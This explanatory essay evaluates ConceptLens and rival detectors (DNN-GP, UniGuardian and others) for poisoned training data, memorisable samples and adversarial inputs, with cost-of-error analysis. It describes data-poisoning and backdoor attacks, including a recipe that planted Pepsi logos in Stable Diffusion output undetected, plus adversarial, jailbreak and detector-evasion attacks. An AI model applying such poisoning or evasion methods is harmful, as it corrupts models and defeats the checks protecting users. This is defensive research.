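A detector can catch faults without identifying their causes if those faults leave the same trace. Chang and colleagues designed ConceptLens on that assumption. In a poisoned pair, the caption doesn't fit the picture. A photograph at high risk of exposure tends to be a poor example of its class, and an adversarial input makes the model give an answer that the picture doesn't support. In each case, a separate model could measure how well the picture matches the words, so the same measurements might work on both training data and a customer's upload.

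### How ConceptLens scores a picture

ConceptLens takes an image and a sentence describing what it should show. The sentence is the image's caption if it has one. If the image has only a label, the user puts the label into a fixed sentence, such as "this is an image of an airplane". ConceptLens passes the image and sentence to ALBEF, a public image-text model pretrained on 14.1 million images, without training it further. ALBEF has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion encoder that combines their outputs.

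Suppose the insurer runs it on a photograph with the sentence "a car with a dented door". The first measurement is image-text similarity. For the second, ConceptLens hides a word, such as "dented", and ALBEF predicts it from the picture and the rest of the sentence. If the photograph shows a dent, ALBEF should give the hidden word a high probability. The third is an attention map, a grid that shows how strongly the fusion encoder links a word to each region of the picture. The map for "door" should be strongest over the door.

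The program then checks whether these numbers are unusual. It uses an elliptic envelope, which assumes that the measurements of clean samples follow a bell curve in every direction and draws an ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) around most of them. The score of a new sample is its Mahalanobis distance from the centre:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of measurements for the sample, μ is the list of their averages over clean samples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. When the measurements are uncorrelated, the formula divides each measurement's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root.

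In an invented example, clean samples have an average similarity of 0.30 (standard deviation 0.05) and an average word probability of 0.60 (standard deviation 0.10). The two measurements are uncorrelated.

| Sample | Similarity | Word probability | Deviations from average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.6 and −0.5 | √(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.78 |
| Suspicious claim | 0.15 | 0.20 | −3 and −4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

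With two measurements, the share of clean samples beyond a distance d is exp(−d²/2). Setting this to 1% gives a cut-off of about 3.03, so the detector accepts the first claim and flags the second. The cut-off rises with the number of measurements and is about 4.8 for ten.

The covariance matrix also lets the detector flag a sample whose values are individually ordinary but rarely occur together. Suppose similarity and word probability are correlated at 0.8, because pictures that match their sentences well usually score high on both. A sample with a similarity of 0.40 and a word probability of 0.80 is two standard deviations above average on each, and its distance is 2.1. A sample with a similarity of 0.40 and a word probability of 0.40 is also two standard deviations from average on each, but in opposite directions, and its distance is 6.3. If the measurements were uncorrelated, both samples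 would have a distance of 2.8, and the detector would accept both.

The 1% figure holds only if the clean measurements follow a bell curve. Probabilities may not, because they lie between 0 and 1 and often bunch near one end, so an operator should check the false positive rate on clean samples that weren't used to fit the envelope.

### Poisoned pairs

Chang and colleagues tested poisoning on 500 dog pictures from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned photographs, and gave each the caption "a photo of a dog". They used two attacks on Stable Diffusion. Nightshade alters dog pictures so that the generator's encoder encodes them as cats, while Object-Backdoor adds a trigger to the caption and changes "dog" to "cat". The team compared ConceptLens with three simpler filters: CLIP's image-text similarity, the similarity between a picture and one that Stable Diffusion generated from its caption,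 and the training loss.

| Filter | Nightshade detected | Object-Backdoor detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 89.4% | 77.2% | 19% |
| Similarity to a generated picture | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| Training loss | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| ConceptLens | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |

A false positive rate of 0.4% is two pictures in 500. Even if the detector performed equally well on all such data, that result would be consistent with any true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The detector's lead over the other filters is far too large to be chance, though they might compare better if their cut-offs were set to give the same false positive rate.

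The bigger problem is that the test was easy. Every clean pair had the same subject and the same caption, so the clean measurements probably varied little and the envelope could be small. In a real training set, captions cover many subjects, and many describe their pictures badly even when they are correctly paired. The envelope would have to be much larger to include these pairs, and a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat might then fall inside it. Huang and colleagues tested their density-based detection on 2.3 million pairs with varied captions, which is much closer to the task a developer faces.

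### Exposed photographs

For privacy, the detector has to find genuine samples that a model is likely to memorise. Chang and colleagues trained 64 shadow models on CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to rank the dataset's pictures by exposure. They took the 200 most and 200 least exposed pictures, and fitted the envelope to the least exposed. ConceptLens flagged all the most exposed pictures, with a false positive rate of 1%. It got the same result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

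The measurements also suggest what makes a picture easy to memorise. In exposed pictures of aeroplanes, the word "airplane" had a lower probability than in less exposed ones, and the difference was larger for "wings". Attention was also weaker and more scattered, whereas in the least exposed pictures it was mostly in the centre. This fits the idea that models memorise poor examples of a class. The insurer's photograph of a vintage car might get a high distance for the same reason.

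However, the test covers only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in two groups of 200 from opposite ends of the exposure ranking. If the envelope also flagged 20% of the 49,600 images in between, the developer would have about 10,100 flags, only 200 of them for the most exposed images, and the published rates would still be 100% and 1%. A better test would score every image and check whether the distances rank them in roughly the same order as LiRA does.

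The models that memorised the pictures were also ordinary image classifiers. ConceptLens uses a multimodal model to measure the pictures, but the test provides no evidence that ConceptLens can find the samples a vision-language or text-to-image model would memorise.

Chang and colleagues describe ConceptLens as an improvement on LiRA because it doesn't need shadow models. However, LiRA tests whether a trained model reveals a sample, while ConceptLens predicts from the sample alone whether a model would. This prediction takes much less compute and comes early enough to change the training set. But whether a model reveals a photograph also depends on what else is in the training data. ConceptLens would give a photograph of a vintage car the same distance whether the training set contained one vintage car or a thousand, unless the developer refitted the envelope.

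They suggest deleting the flagged pictures, and tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had far fewer pictures than others. Deletion changed test accuracy by only 0.85 percentage points, and accuracy became slightly more even across classes. This suggests that deletion does little harm to the model's usefulness, but it doesn't rule out the privacy onion effect.

### Altered images

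To test detection of adversarial inputs, Chang and colleagues attacked image classifiers and kept only the attacks that succeeded. *DNN-GP* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the strongest competing detector, also called DNN-GP. The table gives each detector's detection rate on CIFAR-10, followed by its false positive rate. It includes two versions of ConceptLens: the main one, which uses ALBEF, and one that uses BLIP, another public image-text model.

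| Attack | ConceptLens with ALBEF | ConceptLens with BLIP | DNN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, up to 8 brightness steps | 100%, 1% | 99.5%, 1% | 100%, 4% |
| PGD, up to 8 brightness steps | 93%, 1% | 99.5%, 1.5% | 100%, 4% |
| Three changed pixels | 90%, 0.5% | 100%, 1.5% | 92.5%, 1% |
| JSMA | 96.5%, 1.5% | 98.5%, 1.5% | 99.9%, 4% |
| C&W | 66%, 1.5% | 99.5%, 1% | 100%, 4% |
| DeepFool | 52.5%, 0.5% | 99.5%, 1% | 99.8%, 4% |

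FGSM and PGD use a fixed pixel budget, and ConceptLens caught all of these attacks at budgets of 16 or 32 steps. C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. With ALBEF, ConceptLens missed a third of the C&W images and almost half of the DeepFool ones. Chang and colleagues explain that a large perturbation changes how well the image matches its concept, while a very small one can fool the classifier and leave the match almost intact.

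Changing the underlying model to BLIP raised detection of DeepFool from 52.5% to 99.5% but required more computation. The low detection rate is therefore not a fixed limit of the method. An insurer using ConceptLens would have to test the version it runs, because results from one base model are weak evidence about another.

The choice of attention layer and the detail of the sentence mattered less. Chang and colleagues took their attention maps from the third of ALBEF's six fusion layers because those maps looked most like what a person would highlight. The first two layers were slightly better for detection, averaging 92.6% across the ten attack settings compared with 89.8% for the third. More detailed sentences didn't help much either. On aeroplanes alone, the plain label gave 86% on C&W, while a sentence that also mentioned wings, body and sky gave 84.5%. The longer sentence raised detection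 of DeepFool from 76% to 81.5% but lowered detection of the three-pixel attack from 97.5% to 89%.

Both figures for the plain label on C&W and DeepFool are much higher than those for all ten classes together. This may be because pictures of a single class resemble one another more, which makes the envelope tighter. If so, results could be worse on the insurer's varied photographs than on a set of similar ones.

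#### Which label goes in the sentence?

The sentence in these tests was "this is an image of" followed by what Chang and colleagues call the attacked label, which could mean either the true class or the wrong class that the classifier produced. The difference matters because the insurer doesn't have the true label when a customer uploads a photograph, so the only label available is the assistant's answer.

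If the tests used the wrong class, part of the detector's success could come from an ordinary mismatch, such as a picture of an aeroplane paired with the word "bird". Detecting this would still be useful, but the detector would also flag many clean pictures that the classifier got wrong by itself, so the clean test samples would need to include some of those. If the tests used the true class, the results would be harder to reproduce in a working service.

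#### Attacks on multimodal tasks

Chang and colleagues also tested three tasks that combine images and text. In image-text retrieval, a model finds the caption for a picture. In visual grounding, it finds the region of a picture that a phrase describes, and in visual entailment, it decides whether a picture supports a statement. The table gives detection rates at false positive rates of 1% to 1.5%.

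| Task | Target model | Altered image only | One changed word | Image and text altered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | CLIP | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding | ALBEF | 81% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Entailment | ALBEF | 71% | 94% | 98.5% |

The image-only attack, which had a budget of 2 brightness steps, was the hardest to catch in all three tasks. Still, ConceptLens did much better than the alternatives. Another new method from Chang and colleagues, one of those alternatives, flags a text if ALBEF, given the picture, would have predicted a different word. In retrieval, at a 5% false positive rate, this method caught 89% of the one-word attacks but only 5% of the image-only attacks, no better than guessing.

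None of these tasks involves a model that writes free text, and none of the attacks was a jailbreak, in which the image and text may match.

#### How precise are the rates?

Chang and colleagues report using 500 attacked images and 500 originals. But all of ConceptLens's rates in the main CIFAR-10 comparison are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 of each. Perhaps the rest served another purpose. With 200 originals, a false positive rate of 1.5% would be three images, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%. ConceptLens's apparent advantage over DNN-GP's 4% may therefore be partly chance.

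The paper also defines the false positive rate as the share of faulty samples that the detector labels as original, but that is the miss rate. This is a slip in the wording, because if ConceptLens detected 52.5% of the DeepFool images, its miss rate would be 47.5%, and the table gives 0.5%. The DNN-GP paper has the same wording but then explains its 4% as genuine samples wrongly classified as adversarial.

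On MNIST, both rates for DeepFool and both for JSMA are identical to those on CIFAR-10, although the images and classifiers are different. This may be a copying mistake, so these two rows are weak evidence that the method carries over to another dataset. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ConceptLens caught 97% of DeepFool attacks and 99% of C&W attacks at a 1% false positive rate, in a test with 100 images.

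### Bias in memes

For bias, ConceptLens uses ALBEF's attention maps instead of the envelope. Chang and colleagues generated variants of three popular memes, Doge, Pepe the Frog and Wojak, with prompts that added symbols associated with Mexico or China. They then looked at the attention maps for the country's name. The maps were strongest over objects such as a flag, a sombrero or a pair of chopsticks, and were diffuse when the generator had failed to draw the symbol.

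They also gave each picture a bias score, which combines its similarity s to the country's name with the highest value g in its attention map:

score = 0.5 × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) + 0.5 × (g − g_min) / (g_max − g_min)

The lowest and highest values come from the pictures generated for that country. If similarities range from 0.1 to 0.4 and attention from 0.2 to 1.0, a picture with values of 0.25 and 0.6 gets a score of 0.5. The scale is relative, so a picture can get a high score just for being the best of a bad set. The generator often got the colours of the Mexican flag wrong, even in the highest-scoring pictures for Mexico. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be compared between cultures.

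This makes the score unsuitable for a bias audit, which has to measure gaps between groups. The score shows where a national symbol is, but a person still has to decide whether the picture is insulting. Chopsticks in a picture of a family dinner could get the same attention as chopsticks in a racist meme. ConceptLens reports no detection rate or false positive rate for bias, so it has been tested as a detector for only three of its four risks and is a visual aid for the fourth.

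### Advertisements that no filter caught

Chang and colleagues deliberately produced the paper's most instructive failure to test whether an advertiser could make a text-to-image model draw a particular brand when nobody had asked for it.

Some models already generate certain brands disproportionately often without any known attack. Chang and colleagues used nine models to generate 79,200 pictures of a girl with one of 30 everyday objects, then checked them for logos by eye. For nearly every object that was advertised in the images, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of the branded pictures, often well above its market share. Midjourney put a recognisable logo on 85% of laptops, while DALL-E 3 put one on none. Adding "without brand" to the request cut the share of Stable Diffusion XL's cola pictures with a logo from 40.6% to 20.6%, but raised the share for Flux-1's laptop pictures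 from 24.4% to 59.4%.

For the attack, they collected 125 pictures that clearly showed Pepsi branding, with captions that said only "cola", and duplicated them to make 500 samples. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these and 100,000 ordinary pairs. During the first two passes through the data, requests for cola that didn't mention Pepsi still produced unbranded drinks. After the fourth pass, 3.4% of the pictures had an immediately recognisable Pepsi logo. This rose to 29.0% after the sixth pass and 54.8% after the tenth.

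ConceptLens couldn't filter out the samples because the images matched their captions. Pepsi is a cola, so a picture of a Pepsi can fits the caption "a can of cola". This pair could have the same measurements as the ordinary claim in the earlier example, with a distance of 0.78. Lowering the cut-off far enough to catch it would also flag a large share of the clean data. The clean-label backdoor in Huang and colleagues' tests was hard to detect for a similar reason.

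The advertising attack distorts the proportions of the data. One Pepsi can among the pictures captioned "cola" is normal, but hundreds in a new batch may not be. A developer could count how often each brand appears with each everyday word and compare the counts before and after adding new data. This is closer to a bias audit than to a search for bad samples. As in a bias audit, the baseline is hard to choose, because a brand that sells most of the cola will naturally appear in most of the pictures.

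Deduplication would have helped a little. Each Pepsi picture appeared four times on average, so removing the copies would have left 125 samples. Chang and colleagues don't report how well the attack works with that number, and a real advertiser would have plenty of different pictures.

Another option is an output check that recognises logos, and Chang and colleagues speculate that DALL-E 3 has one. It would work for famous brands but miss any logo that nobody had added to the recogniser.

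### An attacker who knows about ConceptLens

Chang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would find ConceptLens very hard to evade. Developers would keep their version private, so an attacker would first have to build a copy. The attacker would then have to fool the target model while keeping the measurements normal, which takes more computation. They say the detector's "discrete ellipsoidal boundary" would hold back an attacker who could only submit images and observe the detector's decisions.

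ConceptLens doesn't test any of these claims. The argument from secrecy is weak because ALBEF and BLIP are public, and an attacker could estimate what normal measurements look like from ordinary pictures. The argument about the boundary is also weak, because every yes-or-no detector gives discrete decisions and an ellipsoid has a smooth surface. The extra computation is a real obstacle, but Tramèr's reduction is a reason to doubt any claim of near-perfect robustness. The high detection rates are therefore evidence only about attackers who don't know ConceptLens is in use.

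### Earlier and rival attempts

Most defences cover only one kind of input or one stage of a model's life. Sun and colleagues, who include several of the ConceptLens researchers, tested 15 defences for multimodal models. The defences inside the model achieved at most 51.8% accuracy on adversarial examples that changed both image and text, and did poorly against attacks on training. A few other projects have tried to handle several faults together.

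#### DNN-GP

DNN-GP also shares researchers with ConceptLens, but works only on images. It first trains an encoder and a codebook on the same dataset as the model it protects. The codebook is a list of 512 typical patterns, each stored as a vector. The encoder turns a CIFAR-10 picture into a grid of 64 vectors. DNN-GP then replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry and records which entry it chose and how far away that entry was.

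Suppose a codebook has two entries, (0, 0) and (1, 1). A patch of a clean picture at (0.1, 0) is closest to the first entry, at a distance of 0.1. An attack might move the patch to (0.6, 0.7), which changes both its closest entry, now the second, and its distance from that entry, now 0.5. DNN-GP uses a more complicated measure of distance, but the idea is the same. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean samples without assuming they follow a bell curve, then flags pictures with unusual records.

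Wang and colleagues' detector, DNN-GP, caught between 99.8% and 100% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a 4% false positive rate. That rate comes from a setting that lets about 4% of clean samples fall outside the boundary. DNN-GP also caught every image in two sets with added blur, noise and other damage, with false positive rates below 5%. For the three-pixel attack, Wang and colleagues report 100% detection at a 4% false positive rate, while the ConceptLens paper reports 92.5% at 1% for the same detector. The results may differ because the cut-offs were different.

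DNN-GP can also repair inputs. When it rebuilt adversarial images from the codebook, the classifier labelled more than 87% of them correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 2%.

Unlike ConceptLens, DNN-GP has been tested against adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues used the detector itself to guide the attacks, and fewer than 1% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the detector. In one run, 8 out of 10,000 succeeded. They designed these attacks against their own defense, so a more determined outsider might do better, but the tests are stronger evidence than an argument alone. However, DNN-GP needs the dataset to train its encoder, and its tests cover only the inference phase.

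#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Another idea is to measure the local intrinsic dimensionality around a sample, which is how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, the points lie roughly along a line, and the dimension is log 2 / log 2 = 1. If doubling the radius quadruples the number, they fill a surface, and the dimension is log 4 / log 2 = 2. An adversarial change can push a picture away from the surface where clean pictures lie, which tends to raise its local dimension.

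In the DNN-GP comparison, a detector based on this measure had uneven results. It caught 96% of PGD attacks with a 32-step budget, at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but only 54% of FGSM attacks with an 8-step budget, at a false positive rate of 31.5%. It caught no C&W attacks. It also needs attack examples for training, unlike ConceptLens and DNN-GP.

The local dimension of the embeddings is also useful on training data, where Huang and colleagues ranked suspicious pairs with a refinement of SLOF that adjusts for it. But the two detectors share only this quantity. They apply it to different embeddings, combine it with different scores and have separate cut-offs, so good results in one phase don't imply good results in the other.

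#### UniGuardian

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect three kinds of attack on text-only language models: prompt injections, backdoor triggers and adversarial changes to a prompt. In all three, a few words control the answer, so the model's predictions should change sharply if the detector masks those words.

For a prompt of 50 words, UniGuardian makes 100 copies and masks about three words in each. It measures how far each copy shifts the model's scores for the original answer, then calculates how many standard deviations each shift is from the average. The largest of these values is the suspicion score. With ten copies, if nine have a shift of 0.01 and one has a shift of 0.21, the average is 0.03, the standard deviation is 0.06 and the suspicion score is 3. If five have a shift of 0.02 and five have 0.04, the average is the same, but the standard deviation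 is 0.01 and the score is 1.

UniGuardian worked best on backdoors, with AUCs between 0.94 and nearly 1. AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 for prompt injection and from 0.75 to 0.81 for adversarial prompts. Lin and colleagues say that UniGuardian was always the best detector for prompt injection, but their results include a few exceptions. On one dataset with the smallest model, for example, SmoothLLM had an AUC of 0.86 and UniGuardian had 0.80.

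The tests of UniGuardian counted only successful attacks, and the adversarial prompts were simple, such as a film review with the tag "#Disappointed" added. Rewriting a whole prompt weakens the signal because no small group of words is responsible for the answer. UniGuardian can detect a backdoor created during training, but only when someone uses the trigger, and it can't find the poisoned samples that caused the backdoor.

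#### A framework with two detectors

Some systems described as unified consist of separate detectors. *A Unified Lightweight Framework for Detecting Multimodal Attacks* (Sayem, Rakibul Hasan and Islam Anika, 2025) presents one detector for altered images and another for jailbreaks. The first measures image-text similarity and reached an AUC of 0.950. The second uses five statistics about the model's confidence in its words, such as the lowest and the average, and reached 0.979. Both may be useful, but they share no measurements or cut-off, and both work at inference.

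### What would count as one detector?

These systems share different things, and the word "unified" hides the differences.

| System | Phases tested | What is shared between faults |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptLens | Training and inference | Base model, types of measurement and outlier test, except for bias |
| DNN-GP | Inference | Measurements, trained boundary and cut-off within each dataset |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Training and inference, in separate studies | One geometric quantity |
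| UniGuardian | Inference | One suspicion score |
| Sayem and colleagues | Inference | The name |

ConceptLens has been tested the most broadly, but it is better described as a method for making detectors than as a single detector. Chang and colleagues fitted the envelope to a different clean set for each risk: dogs with identical captions, the least exposed CIFAR-10 pictures, or unaltered test images. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 also changes from attack to attack, which wouldn't happen if the envelope and clean set were fixed.

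Refitting is legitimate, and may be the only sensible way to use the method, because "clean" means something different in each test. Flagging the photograph of the vintage car is a success if the insurer is looking for exposed samples but a false positive if it is looking for poisoned ones. The photograph's distance is the same in both cases and measures only how unusual it is, so the detector needs further information to tell a rare photograph from a false one.

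To test whether one detector covers both phases, researchers would fit one envelope to a large and varied clean set and fix its cut-off. They would then apply it to poisoned pairs, training samples across the whole range of exposure, and adversarial inputs, with rare but harmless pictures in every group. Chang and colleagues have shown that one set of measurements can be informative in both phases, but they haven't run this test.

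## What must detection cover in each phase, and what do its errors cost?

Even if the same measurements work in both phases, the people using them work under different conditions. A developer can spend weeks cleaning a dataset and delete thousands of samples without upsetting anyone, while the insurer has a few seconds to accept or refuse a customer's photograph. The table lists five points at which someone can check for faults.

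| Checkpoint | What the operator judges | Evidence available | Time | Cost of a false alarm | Possible action after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset before training | Each sample, and the mix of samples | Images, captions, their origins, embeddings | Hours to weeks | One good sample lost, or a minute of a reviewer's time | Delete or relabel the sample; check others from the same supplier |
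| Finished weights | The whole model | Parameters, test prompts, sometimes a trusted earlier version | Minutes to days | A sound model rejected or retrained for nothing | Repair or replace the model |
| Input | One request | Photograph, text, hidden states, the user's earlier requests | Under a second to a few seconds | An honest user delayed or refused | Ask for another photograph, pass the case to a person, or refuse |
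| Single output | One answer or picture | The output and the request behind it | A few seconds | A good answer withheld | Withhold it, generate another, or ask a person |
| Many outputs over time | Rates, and gaps between groups | Logs, complaints, group labels | Weeks or months | An investigation of a fair model | Correct past decisions, then retrain or withdraw the model |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes unintended changes in a model's output to factors affecting the model, its input or its training data, whether or not an attacker is involved. The first three checkpoints cover these same factors, and the last two are for faults that the first three miss.

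None of the five can replace the others. A false verdict in an old claim is easiest to find by comparing it with the claim's photograph before training spreads its effect across the parameters. The insurer can check a customer's photograph for a house number only once the customer uploads it, and measuring the gap between villas and tower blocks takes hundreds of outputs. Access also limits the choice, since the insurer never had the pretraining data and a firm that rents a closed model has neither the data nor the weights.

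### Rare faults and false alarms

As in the insurer's earlier screening example, most alarms can be false when bad samples are rare. If π is the base rate (the share of samples that are bad), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

ConceptLens achieved 100% detection with 0.4% false positives on dog pictures. At those rates, a filter applied to 3 million image-caption pairs, 300 of them poisoned, would flag all 300 poisoned pairs and about 12,000 of the 2,999,700 clean ones. Only 2.4% of the roughly 12,300 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

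For a developer, this is still a good result. Reviewing the flagged pairs at 30 seconds each would take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for the whole dataset. The developer could also delete every flagged pair without review and lose only 0.4% of the clean data, which would usually make little difference to the model.

The loss can be serious if it falls mainly on a rare group, which can happen because many filters look for unusual samples. Suppose 3,000 of the clean pairs show people using wheelchairs, and the filter flags 30% of them. The dataset loses 900 of these pairs, but the overall false positive rate can still be 0.4% if the filter flags 0.37% of the other clean pairs. If the developer refits the filter to the cleaned data and it again flags 30% of the wheelchair pairs, only 49% of the original 3,000 remain. In practice, OpenAI's 2022 filter for sexual and violent images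 reduced mentions of women more than mentions of men. A developer should measure the false positive rate for each group that matters, and send flagged samples from rare groups to a reviewer.

The same calculation gives a much worse result at inference. Suppose the insurer receives a million requests, of which 100 are adversarial, the same 0.01% share as in the dataset. ConceptLens detected 93% of one type of altered image with 1% false positives. At those rates, the detector would stop 93 attacks and block about 10,000 honest users, or about 108 for each attack stopped. If staff spent five minutes on each blocked request, they would need about 840 hours. Asking for a second photograph would do less harm than refusing the claim, though a customer who sends the same file again will probably get the same result.

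For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0093%, or one honest request in 10,750. If a detector flags none of *n* clean samples, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a detector meets the required rate, the insurer would therefore need to test it on about 32,000 clean photographs without a single false alarm. The ConceptLens tests used at most a few hundred per comparison.

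Attackers can also change the base rate. If fraudsters share a working method and adversarial requests rise from 100 to 10,000 per million, the same detector catches 9,300 attacks and blocks 9,900 honest users, so nearly half of its alarms are now correct. During such a wave, the insurer might reasonably accept a false positive rate that it would reject in a normal month.

Scanning downloaded weights has the same problem on a smaller scale. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 92% of backdoored models and 13% of clean ones, roughly the rates found for CLIP encoders, then about one alarm in 15 is correct. But the insurer downloads few models, so it can investigate each alarm thoroughly or get another copy from the original developer.

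### Why one threshold can't serve both phases

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed fault. If a sample has a probability *p* of being bad, flagging it is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting it through is higher:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

In terms of the likelihood ratio Λ (here for bad samples against good ones) and the base rate π, the rule becomes

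Λ > (*F* / *M*) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose losing a clean training pair costs one cent, and each missed poisoned pair adds $10 to the expected damage. With a base rate of 0.01%, the developer should flag any pair with a likelihood ratio above 10. For uploads, suppose it costs $10 to check an honest customer's photograph by hand and $1,000 to pay a false claim. With the same base rate, the threshold rises to 100. A photograph with a ratio of 30 should therefore be left out of the training set but accepted from a customer.

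These costs are invented, and the rule treats each missed fault as a separate loss. That fits false claims reasonably well but fits poisoning poorly, because the damage from poisoning depends on how many bad samples remain. A filter that caught 99% of 300 poisoned pairs would leave three, and three were enough for targeted poisoning of CLIP to succeed 40% of the time. But stopping 99% of altered uploads would prevent about 99% of the losses if the claims were of similar value.

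At inference, the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 7% chance of getting past the detector and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 52% chance that at least one succeeds. The insurer can reduce this risk without changing the threshold by having a person review a customer's claims after the first few alarms. This doesn't work for a dataset filter because the samples have already been collected. However, the developer can rank the whole dataset before deciding how much to delete, whereas the input detector has to classify each photograph as it arrives.

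### Several checks on one request

An operator may run four checks on the same request, for altered pixels, jailbreaks, private details and harmful output. If each wrongly flags 1% of good cases, any one of them can block a request, and their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ = 3.9%

If four independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of honest requests, together they raise false alarms on about 39,400 requests in a million, compared with 10,000 for a single check. To keep the total at 1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.25%, and a threshold that strict can make a detector miss many more attacks. One jailbreak detector caught nearly all attacks of one kind at a 10% false positive rate but none of them at 1%.

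The combined false alarm rate of 3.9% assumes that the four checks raise false alarms independently. The rate would be 1% if they all flagged the same honest requests, and 4% if their false alarms never overlapped. Dark or blurred photographs might set off several checks at once, which would bring the rate below 3.9%. But the checks may also miss the same attacks. If two checks each catch 80% of attacks, 4% of attacks get past both when their misses are independent, and 20% when they miss the same ones. Checks that use the same visual encoder are more likely to share misses, so the operator should test all four together on the same clean and adversarial photographs.

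When several checks look for the same fault, the operator can require at least two to agree. With four independent checks that each have a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate falls to 0.06%. If each check catches half of the attacks, the detection rate also falls, from 94% when one alarm is enough to 69%. Requiring agreement doesn't work for checks that look for different faults, since a check for private details can't confirm an alarm about altered pixels.

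Another arrangement, as in VALD, is to run a fast check on every request and a slow one only on those it flags. If the fast check flags 5% of honest requests and the slow one flags 10% of those, the system blocks only 0.5% of honest requests. It also catches fewer attacks. If each check catches 95% of the attacks it examines, the two together catch about 90%.

### What the two phases can share

The two phases need different thresholds but can share much of the other work. The developer can compute embeddings and image-text similarities with one program and store them in one format. When staff confirm that a customer's photograph contains a trigger, they can search the training data for images with similar embeddings. If they find a suspicious sticker in the training data, they can also look for it in uploads. However, a weakness in the shared encoder then affects both searches.

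For each request, the insurer could log the model version, the detector's score, the answer and any later correction by a person. Staff who discover a false estimate could then find every similar case since the last update. The log contains private data, so any limit on how long the insurer keeps uploads has to cover it too. The insurer should also screen logged requests before training on them, since an adversarial photograph that the input check missed could become a poisoned sample in the next model's training data.

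#### Tracing a bad output to training samples

Data attribution estimates which training samples led a model to a particular output. One way to define the influence of sample *i* on an output *z* is

influence(*i*, *z*) = L(*z* | trained without *i*) − L(*z* | trained with *i*)

Here L is the model's loss on that output. If the insurer's assistant has a loss of 0.2 on a false "write-off" verdict, and a version trained without one old claim has a loss of 0.9, the claim's influence is 0.7. To measure this for all 50,000 claims, the insurer would have to train 50,000 models, which would take 137 years at one a day.

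A common shortcut uses the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, which has one number for each parameter. A small training step of size η on sample *i* changes the loss on *z* by approximately

−η × (∇L(*z*) · ∇L(*i*))

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient for the false verdict is (0.6, 0.8). One claim has the gradient (0.5, 0.5). The dot product of the two gradients is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, so training on this claim made the false verdict more likely. A second claim has the gradient (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with the verdict's gradient is zero, so training on it had almost no effect. Real models have billions of parameters, and the gradients change during training, so the result is an estimate.

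*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method for vision-language models that also tries to identify the part of the picture involved. It traces a prediction from influential training examples, through a small set of learned concepts common to images and text, to particular phrases and image regions. In tests on two model families and three tasks, concepts ranked by influence affected the model's behaviour substantially more than concepts chosen for being strongly active or frequent. For the insurer, such a method might link a false verdict to a group of old claims and to the bumper sticker they share.

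The image could also strongly change which training examples mattered most, but have much less effect on the concepts. An investigator who keeps only the customer's question and the assistant's answer, without the image, could therefore trace the error to the wrong samples. The concepts may be a more stable starting point than the ranked examples.

Attribution doesn't establish that an influential sample is bad. The most influential claim behind a correct estimate may be a good example of the same damage. Poisoned samples can also hide one another's influence. If a backdoor works equally well with 300 or 299 poisoned samples, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero by the definition above. The investigator therefore has to remove the suspected samples as a group, retrain the model and check whether the fault disappears.

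### What broad benchmarks test

A broad benchmark asks a finished model many questions and scores its answers, so it gives evidence about inputs and outputs. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiTrust-X, which covers truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy with 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs. Average scores for the 30 models tested ranged from 39.9 out of 100 for mPLUG-Owl to 78.3 for GPT-4-Vision. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the ranking is of little use for judging current products.

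General ability and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.69, so differences in ability account for about half of the variation in trustworthiness scores (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Adversarial changes to images sometimes cut captioning accuracy from above 90% to below 20%. Another test gave the models private details in a conversation and later asked for them. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of the time when the conversation was text only, 25.7% when the testers added an unrelated picture and 1.5% when they added a related one. A privacy test without pictures would therefore have missed most of that leakage.

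Zhang and colleagues also tested eight ways of improving a model, and none helped with everything. The table shows three of them applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on examples that include many refusals, FARECLIP replaces its visual encoder with one trained on adversarial images, and ETA checks and corrects answers at inference.

| Version | Resistance to jailbreaks | Adversarial robustness | Basic truthfulness |
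|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 |
| VLGuard | 97.6 | 34.4 | 48.0 |
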